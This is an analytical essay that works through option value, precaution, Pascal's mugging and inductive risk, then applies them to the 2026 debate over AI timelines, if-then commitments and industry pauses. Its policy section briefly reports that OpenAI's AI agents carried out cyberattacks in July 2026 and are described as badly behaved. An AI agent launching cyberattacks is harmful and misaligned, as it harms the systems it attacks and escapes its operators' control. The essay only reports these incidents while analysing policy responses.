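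Now suppose the measure takes two years to build. Nothing they do will protect them in the first two years. If they start today, they will be safe from the beginning of year three, and if they wait for the study, from the beginning of year four. Waiting therefore exposes them in year three. If the chance of arrival in that year is 4%, waiting costs

0.04 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 16.

This is more than the 12 they would save, so they should act now, even though the measure is no cheaper or more likely to work than before.

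In general, let q be the chance that the measure is right, C its cost, L the loss it would prevent and p the chance of arrival in the year that delay leaves exposed. Waiting is better if (1 − q)C is greater than pqL, or in other words if

p < (1 − q)C/(qL).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 3%. It would fall to 0.5% if the measure had an 80% chance of being right, and rise to 18% if the chance were only 10%. When to act can therefore depend as much on confidence in the measure as on confidence in the forecast.

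The decision-makers should wait whether p is 1% or 2%, so they don't need to know which it is. They don't need to agree about 2050 either. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* argues that forecasts are more valuable when someone commissions them for a particular decision, such as whether to leave a job to found a company, and that most forecasting questions about AI aren't tied to a decision. These decision-makers would do better to ask "Is the chance of arrival in year three above 3%?" than "When will it arrive?"

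### Is the measure worth having at all?

The threshold only compares acting now with acting in a year's time. To find out whether to act at all, the decision-makers need the chance of arrival over the measure's whole life. Take the version that works at once, and suppose that it lasts ten years and that the chance of arrival is 1% in each of them, or 10% in total. Buying it today is worth

0.4 × 0.10 × 1,000 − 20 = 20.

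If they wait for the study, nine years of risk remain and they buy only if the measure is right. That is worth

0.4 × (0.09 × 1,000 − 20) = 28.

The measure passes an ordinary cost-benefit test today, but waiting is still better by 8. Waiting can also be worthwhile when the measure fails that test. If the chance of arrival were only 0.3% a year, buying today would lose 8 on average, while waiting for the study would still be worth 2.8. Someone who rejected the measure because it fails the test today would forgo that 2.8.

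Decision-makers can often start by paying for only part of a measure. Suppose in the two-year version the plans cost 5 in the first year and construction costs 15 in the second. Decision-makers can order the plans now while the study runs, and cancel if the measure turns out to be useless.

| Course of action (two-year version) | Expected waste on a useless measure | Expected loss from exposure in year three | Total |
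|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the full 20 now | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Wait for the study, then start | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Order the plans now, build if the study approves | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Ordering the plans is much better than the other two options. Before arguing about whether to act now or wait, people should check whether the slowest part of the preparation is also cheap.

### What the example leaves out

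The study is free and always right, which is generous. Suppose instead that it gives the correct verdict 80% of the time. It will then approve the measure in 44% of cases (32% correctly and 12% wrongly), and in the ten-year example waiting is worth

0.32 × 90 − 0.44 × 20 = 20.

This is exactly what buying today is worth, so a moderately unreliable study removes the whole advantage of waiting.

The example also ignores interest, and it assumes that a measure of the right kind will still be worth building after the study. It treats a loss of 1,000 as fifty times as bad as a loss of 20. A family or company that would be ruined by losing 1,000 should act sooner, because for them the loss is worse than that. On the other hand, the measure might itself do harm, or the 20 might protect people better if spent on a different danger.

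The probabilities are the hardest part to check. The 4% is the chance that the technology arrives and the loss occurs if nobody takes precautions. If a high estimate leads people to take precautions, as with the millennium bug, nobody can find out whether the estimate was correct. *Hurdles* points out that people learn the answers to other questions, such as whether a technology will kill most of humanity, only when it is too late to use them. People can still test forecasts of earlier events, such as whether a prototype will work by next summer.

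### Option value and the value of information

The 12 that the decision-makers save by waiting is an option value, which is what people gain by postponing a costly or irreversible step until they know more. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for decisions about developing wilderness. Suppose that building a dam in a valley is worth 20. The wild valley is worth either 0 or 30, with equal chances, and people will know which next year. If they had to decide now, they would do better to build, because the wild valley is worth 15 on average. But suppose they can wait, and a dam built a year later is worth 19. They can then keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 30 and build the dam if it is worth 0, which gives an average of 24.5 instead of 20. Waiting has this advantage even for people who don't mind risk, because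 they can't use next year's information once they have flooded the valley.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The definition requires people to learn something during the delay. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) calls Arrow and Fisher's assumption "independent learning", because the information arrives with time whatever anyone decides. This assumption is realistic for some questions, but others get an answer only if somebody acts. For example, a small trial of a vaccine may show more than another year of discussion. Waiting to know more is a good reason for delay only if somebody is going to find out more before the deadline.

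Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that could build a factory has something like a financial option, which it uses up by building. The factory's expected profit therefore has to cover the value of the lost option as well as the cost of construction. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) considers how their concept relates to the one Fisher had developed with Arrow. The terms are easy to confuse because, in the ten-year example, one writer might use "option value" for the 12 that people save by learning and another for the 8 that remains after subtracting the cost of delay.

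The value of information is the amount by which it improves a decision. Learning today whether the measure is right would be worth 12 to the decision-makers. The same answer would be worth only 8 if they had to wait a year for it, and nothing if it would not change what they do. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that, for a simple choice between full development and none, Arrow and Fisher's option value is distinct from the value of information but bounded by it.

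### When both mistakes are permanent

Arrow and Fisher's argument supports delaying the dam because building it is irreversible. If a factory is poisoning a lake that will never recover, waiting causes irreversible harm, so the same argument supports controlling the pollution now. People can lift the controls later if the lake turns out to matter less than they thought.

Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of equipment that has only one use, such as a fishing fleet, and notes that the costs of a policy may be as permanent as its benefits. A country that closes its nuclear power stations as a precaution can't easily get its engineers back. So the advice to keep options open is useful only after someone has listed the options that each course of action would close. In the worked example, nobody can recover either the 20 or the 1,000, and the decision depends on their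 sizes and probabilities.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting can also make a technology harder to control. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their lives and businesses around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentioned an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

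Suppose that in the worked example the price of the measure rises from 20 to 50 during the year of study. If the decision-makers wait, they have a 0.4 probability of paying 50, so they pay 20 on average, the same as if they had bought the measure at once. Waiting therefore saves them nothing, and even a small chance that the technology will arrive during the delay is a reason to act now.

The dilemma doesn't mean that early control is always better. The royal commission could have made strict rules about dust and done nothing about road deaths or exhaust fumes. Late control can also work. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, a group of gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut their use, more than fifty years after companies started selling them. It helped that manufacturers could develop substitutes.

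Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are easy to discover and cheap to correct. Ordering the plans before paying for construction is one such decision.

### The precautionary principle

Many people think that society should be careful with a technology that might do serious harm, without working out any probabilities. This idea is called the precautionary principle, but the name covers several different rules. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, at a United Nations conference on the environment. Under that version, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A stronger version forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

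The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. If regulators test new medicines more strictly, they protect patients from harmful drugs but delay helpful ones for patients who need them now. If a government bans nuclear power, it may burn more coal. In each case, someone who applied the principle consistently would have to reject both the technology and restrictions on it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance because people notice the vivid danger and overlook the others. They also tend to feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain.

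This objection succeeds against the strong version. In the worked example, nobody has proved that the measure is harmless or that going without it is safe, so the rule would forbid both choices. But the objection doesn't affect the Rio version, and Sunstein accepts mild rules of that kind. The Rio version rules out the mistake of treating an unproven danger as if its probability were zero. It doesn't settle whether the decision-makers should wait for the study, because their reason for waiting is that the study may save them money.

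The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggested in 2006 that people should concentrate on avoiding the worst outcome only when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about the gains they would give up, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. This avoids the paralysis, but the three conditions are rarely all met. For example, a new medicine that might cure somebody fails the second condition, because people care about the possible cure.

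### Pascal's mugging

If people multiply probabilities by stakes, it seems that anyone can manipulate them by describing large enough stakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven justifies a religious life. Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a finite number of people, one with more digits than there are atoms in the known universe.

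The threat is almost certainly false, but a few symbols are enough to write an enormous number. By adding one more symbol, the stranger can raise the stakes vastly without making the story much more complicated. If a story's probability depends on how complicated it is, the probability will fall much more slowly than the stakes rise. Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than pay, but that he had no satisfactory solution.

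In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, then tomorrow the mugger will repay him many times over. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres. When the mugger raises the offer to 20,000, Pascal says the chance is now much lower, because he doubts the mugger has that much money.

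The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 1 in 10¹⁶. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, or 10¹⁸. The expected gain is

10¹⁸/10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days,

and Pascal hands over his wallet. He made his mistake, it seems, when he agreed to one probability for every promise. When the offer was in livres, he had lowered the probability as the promise grew, and that had protected him.

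*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugger who is harder to dismiss because he doesn't need magic. He is a stranger in a pub who wants Pascal to buy him a pint, and his argument relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it.

### Why rough estimates should shrink

Some donors had told GiveWell, which recommends charities, to follow whichever calculation gave the largest number. Co-founder Holden Karnofsky replied in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that a rough estimate should count for less than a careful one, even if the rough one is as likely to be too low as too high.

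He compares a new restaurant whose three reviews average 5 stars with an older one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant. A website that ranks beers makes a similar adjustment by adding ten imaginary reviews, each with the average score of 3.66. This method gives the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

For charities, Karnofsky starts with a prior for how much good an action does, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of that good has its own bell curve of possible errors. By Bayes' rule, the best combined figure is the average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Dario Amodei, whose forecast Dev is judging, wrote up this mathematics for GiveWell years before Anthropic existed.

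Suppose the estimate is X and is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The combined figure is

(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²)/(1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1).

An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of a million to about a millionth, so larger claims get less weight. By contrast, a donor who says "there's a 99.99% chance that this is worthless, but it might be worth a million" gets an expected value of 100.

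The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. A bell-curve prior makes it practically impossible for one action to be a thousand times as good as a typical one, and some actions may be that good. How far an estimate shrinks depends on how its error compares with the spread of the prior. With an error of 1, the same as the prior's standard deviation, an estimate of 10 shrinks only to 5, and with an error of 0.1 it hardly shrinks. Karnofsky admits that it isn't clear which prior to use for a charity, and he trusts his intuitions more than the formula. But the formula shows that it can be rational to give a huge, poorly supported estimate less weight than a modest one.

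The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that someone facing tiny chances of enormous gains has to accept one of three unattractive positions. The first is to be reckless, giving up a sure benefit for a minute chance of a vast one. The second is to be timid, sometimes refusing an arbitrarily large gain because it brings a slight extra risk. The third is to rank options inconsistently, preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C.

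### Why 5% is different

A warning about a catastrophe is a Pascal's mugging only if the probability is tiny, though people sometimes apply the term to any such warning because the stakes are so large. Fewer than one in twenty homes catch fire each year, and people don't regard fire insurance as a Pascal's mugging.

Forecasters can also check their calibration at 5% with a few hundred claims. Nobody could check a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion this way, and Pascal would have had no better reason to choose that figure than to choose one a million times smaller.

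A 5% chance can justify action without astronomical stakes. If a measure is sure to prevent a loss of 1,000, a 5% chance of that loss justifies spending up to 50 on it. If the true chance is only half as high, the measure is still worth 25, so spending 20 is still reasonable. By contrast, the mugger's argument works only if he can keep raising the stakes to offset whatever probability Pascal chooses.

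The relevant probability is the chance that the step makes a difference. Suppose a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, but a donor's £10 has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it. The donor is then relying on a tiny probability, even though the danger is substantial. A government that can pay for a whole programme with a 10% chance of success is relying on a much larger one. Karnofsky's argument doesn't rule out work on extinction risks, but it implies that people who ask for money should show that their work is likely to help.

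### Do high stakes lower the standard of evidence?

Homeowners insure against fires that they don't expect. One way to describe this is that high stakes make weak evidence good enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner defended a version of this view in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), where "qua" means "in the role of". He argued that accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb test would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

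Suppose that selling a sound batch gains 1, while selling faulty buckles loses 5 and selling the poisonous drug loses 1,000. If the gain is B, the loss is L and the chance of a fault is p, selling is worthwhile when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means when

p < B/(B + L).

The limit is about 17% for the buckles and 0.1% for the drug. If the manufacturer's credence in a fault is 5% in both cases, it should sell the buckles and hold back the drug, because the stakes are different.

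Jeffrey (1956) made essentially this reply to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He denied that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake. The same finding may matter to a hospital, an insurer and a farmer, and no single standard of acceptance would suit all three.

Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has still made a value judgement. This seems mistaken, at least about credences, because Dev can hold a credence of 10% and act on it without first deciding whether to accept the statement "my credence is 10%". Rudner's argument is more convincing when applied to the work that leads to the number, because somebody has to decide when to stop collecting data,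 and it is sensible to collect more when lives depend on the result.

The dispute continues. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele argues that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For instance, an adviser's choice between "likely" and "very likely" may reasonably depend on which misunderstanding would do more harm. In *Individual values and inductive risk*, Hatchwell draws on more recent theories of rational belief to defend Jeffrey's reply.

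Someone who has to decide when to act has a practical reason to follow Jeffrey, because stakes that influence both the credence and the decision are counted twice. In the first version of the worked example, the chance of arrival this year was 1% and the expected loss from waiting was 4, so waiting was right. If an adviser reports 4% to be on the safe side, the expected loss appears to be 16, and the decision-makers buy the measure too soon. Another adviser, worried about wasting money, might lower the 4% in the two-year version to 1%, and the decision-makers would wait when they should have started building. Both advisers should report the chance they believe and argue separately about the size of the loss.

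## What to do while the timing of advanced AI is disputed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI, like electricity, to transform society over decades. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, thinks AI systems could start improving themselves within a few years, which would make change much faster. Both groups expect AI to change the world, but they disagree about how much governments should do before the evidence is clearer.

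### Slow adoption and strong defences

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in an April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They don't use "normal" to mean unimportant. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they criticise both utopian and dystopian predictions for treating AI as "akin to a separate species".

The forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on the delay between inventing something and using it. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor, and a few people start using them. People and institutions adapt to what the products can do only later. Factories took about forty years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings around it.

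In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, named after the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan applied this in May 2026 to Amodei's warning about office jobs. They think rapid, widespread job losses are unlikely because firms need time to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. Dev has the same doubt about adoption.

They don't apply the same argument to criminals, who can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adapt. They think the outcome of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. For example, a hospital with offline backups can recover from a cyberattack no matter which AI system helped plan it.

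They oppose what they call extraordinary government intervention, and list three features that make a measure more extraordinary:

- It restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it does harm.
- It falls on people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of making laws, for instance through an emergency order.

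The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. They also doubt that governments could stop dangerous AI from spreading. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and other countries can match the leading systems within months, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

That is a good argument against relying on secrecy for decades, but a few months of secrecy can still be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this and say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A legal scholar points out on Jotwell that their argument is also compatible with laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

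### The case for preparing at once

The AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. It also disputed that adoption was slow, since many professionals were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise.

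Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that the large number of AI papers might hide a lack of new ideas, because nearly everyone was still building on the same basic design, the transformer. One of the reply's authors answered that papers are an input, and that the output was improving fast. With computing power held constant, AI had become about twice as efficient every year. He compared the transformer to the wheel, which has kept its shape from ox-carts to bullet trains.

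They also disagreed about whether human ability is close to a natural limit. The reply argued that if it were, the best mathematicians would cluster just below the limit, whereas larger populations seem to keep producing better ones. A reader objected that Gauss and Einstein don't seem vastly cleverer than Aristotle, although far more people were alive in their time. Another reader answered that the size of the human pelvis limits the size of the brain, a constraint computers don't have. That answer seems right, but it shows only that machines could surpass human ability, not when they might.

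The most important difference between the forecasts is who has to adopt the technology. Mass unemployment requires millions of employers to change how they work. A loop of self-improvement could begin inside one AI company that uses its own systems for research, even if hospitals and law firms haven't adopted them. Slow adoption is therefore a strong argument against Amodei's forecast about jobs, but a weak one against the AI Futures Project's forecast. A better objection to that forecast is that the feedback Cunningham and colleagues estimated is still too weak to sustain itself.

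oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Perhaps they would, but other people enjoy dramatic forecasts, and neither preference is evidence about AI.

### What both sides would do now

In November 2025, members of the two groups published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agreed on. They expected AI to behave like a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, which they agreed would not be normal if it came soon. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and that these systems should not control critical infrastructure.

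Both sides supported policies more modest than their forecasts. They favoured transparency, audits and reporting by AI companies. They also wanted governments to employ enough experts to follow what those companies are doing and to watch for any secret attempt to speed up AI research dramatically. People who expect slow progress can support these measures because they provide evidence, while those who expect explosive progress can support them because they might provide a warning.

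People who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive still disagree about whether governments should do more. If it is only a few years away, a government may have to restrict companies before anyone has shown that their products do harm. If it is decades away, the government can strengthen its defences and correct its laws as it learns.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which about a hundred experts wrote for some thirty governments under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless and hard to remove. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance may leave them no time to act. Waiting has option value, and lead time determines how long they can safely wait.

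In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives an example of the drawback of acting too early. He says that calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day couldn't plan, deceive or carry out cyberattacks to any great extent, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are worth studying for this purpose.

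He is probably right about research on the models themselves. But governments could have used those years to hire inspectors, write laws and help companies secure their computers against theft. This work takes time and doesn't require a dangerous model to practise on. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If institutions are that slow, people should start talking to them early.

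An early rule can also measure the wrong thing. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed basing safety thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that different companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements that come from reasoning step by step. A law that relied on perplexity alone could let a much more capable model through.

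### Three ways to act without agreeing on a date

People who disagree about timing can still compare what each policy would cost them if they turned out to be wrong.

| Policy | If advanced AI comes late | If it comes early |
|---|---|---|
| Measures that are useful anyway | Little waste, because they also protect against ordinary dangers | Only what people have finished in time will help |
| Better measurement | Money and experts' time, and some tests that go out of date | A warning, which protects nobody unless someone acts on it |
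| If-then commitments | The cost of testing, and sometimes of a false alarm | Good protection if the trigger comes early enough and companies keep their word |
| Strict limits now | Years of lost benefits, and rules that may be hard to remove | The most protection, if governments can enforce the limits |

Some measures are useful on any timeline, such as backups, faster repair of software faults and better monitoring of disease outbreaks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Stephens quotes the original essay's outline, which makes this kind of resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks. But such measures may be too small. They might protect a hospital from criminals using today's AI but not from a system far more capable than the hospital's defenders.

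They can also go out of date. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but the hospital manager who is replacing old encryption would still do well to choose a system that will be easy to replace.

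More generally, better measurement can show who is right about timing. In May 2026 Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that, by Google's account, the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had not checked whether the agents had copied existing code, and it hadn't released the prompt, the code or the logs. The result may still be impressive, but outsiders can't tell how impressive, so it should hardly change their estimates.

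Independent evaluators working inside AI companies could answer such questions. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give evaluators the kind of access employees have. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them everything promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law but hides what matters.

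### Agreeing in advance what would trigger action

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, proposes a third approach. A company or government names a dangerous capability and the safeguards it would require. If tests show that a model has the capability, the company delays the model until the safeguards are in place. For instance, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to protect it against theft and misuse before proceeding. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, so he has an interest in how people judge its policies.

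The approach appeals to people who disagree about dates because they can sign the same agreement without settling who is right. A sceptic can promise a lot at a low expected cost. Suppose the safeguards cost 100, to be paid only if they are needed. Someone who sees a 5% chance of needing them within ten years expects to pay 5, while someone who sees a 60% chance expects to pay 60 but thinks the money well spent.

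The trigger for preparing safeguards has to come early enough for them to be ready before the danger begins. Suppose that the danger begins when AI can do tasks that take a person 320 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. If the safeguards take four months to prepare, work must start when AI can do 160-hour tasks. If they take a year, it must start at 40 hours, and if they take two years, at 5 hours, when the danger would still look remote. A company that tested its models only every four months could also notice the trigger a whole doubling late.

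If-then commitments therefore work best for quick responses, such as delaying a release. New laws and secure data centres may take so long that the trigger would have to come before there was much evidence. People would do better to start on those now if they are useful anyway, or to pay for the slowest part first, as in the example where decision-makers ordered plans before construction.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

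Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known example of an if-then commitment. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument supports this change. Suppose four companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, or about 4% in total. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 3%. But if the other three cut corners to win its customers, and each one's chance rises to 1.5%, the total rises to about 4.5%.

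But every company can make this argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The calculation could also favour pausing, since Amodei says that other companies often copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff, and OpenAI matched its promise about evaluators within hours. The commitment failed where it mattered most, because a promise to delay means little if the company can withdraw it when a delay becomes expensive.

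After its agents' cyberattacks in July 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September, after further incidents, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says this had a "real competitive cost". The company released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than eight weeks after announcing the September pause.

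These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes give up time for safety, but weak evidence that if-then commitments work. OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong, whereas a commitment of Karnofsky's kind is supposed to take effect before the harm. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, which suggests that the existing ones were inadequate.

Anthropic's latest delay came in November, when it postponed pre-training of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, by at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier and had not promised this delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that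 smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives examples of restraint succeeding and failing. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar and agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA research. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died. AI companies look more like Boeing than like the biologists, because they are competing for customers and investors.

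### The argument over pace

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed evaluators inside companies, then common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments.

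*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace. They didn't all endorse the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman agreed to admit evaluators, while Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't stop a company from using the model to build the next one.

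Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A company can consistently support delaying a particular model without believing that everyone should slow down, but this approach leaves each company to judge its own safeguards.

President Trump refused because he feared losing ground to China. Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins" in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and reports that China's side dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Trump's concern is reasonable if only American companies slow down. Amodei shares part of it, since he wants to keep restricting AI chip exports to China. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and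 American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

Other critics doubted that progress had sped up at all. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities also rose at about its usual rate over the year to September, which is hard to reconcile with "drastically faster". Amodei can reply that he sees models the public hasn't, and that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make that estimate, and Claude leading more of the research doesn't necessarily mean that progress is faster.

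On the public evidence, the critics seem to be right so far. If AI is speeding up its own development, the index should start to rise faster once the resulting models come out. Dev could write down now how large a rise by the end of 2027 would change his mind. Amodei's second reason doesn't depend on this dispute, because capabilities can outgrow safeguards even if they improve at a steady pace.

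### Where things stood in December

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned his proposals into an outline for a law. The law would require risk assessments, independent tests and evaluators inside companies, and let regulators block models with inadequate safeguards. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

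Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version of the waiting period. If each generation of models takes four months to build and all work on the next one stops during the wait, a 14-day wait would add about 12% to the time each generation takes, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 50–75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

A few hours after Amodei's plan came out, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but InfoCom notes that it didn't specify who would enforce them. David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't. His suspicion is reasonable, especially since Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days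 earlier. But a rule that helps Anthropic could also reduce the danger, so Sacks's objection is a better reason to exempt small models than to have no rules.

Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't show, that Anthropic can build such systems safely and would notice if it couldn't.

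By 2 December, eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed no new law on the subject. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though Trump may resist. Anthropic must also decide that month whether to extend its delay, which it has said it will do if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security. To make that an if-then commitment, it would have to say beforehand how much progress is enough, and let someone else check.
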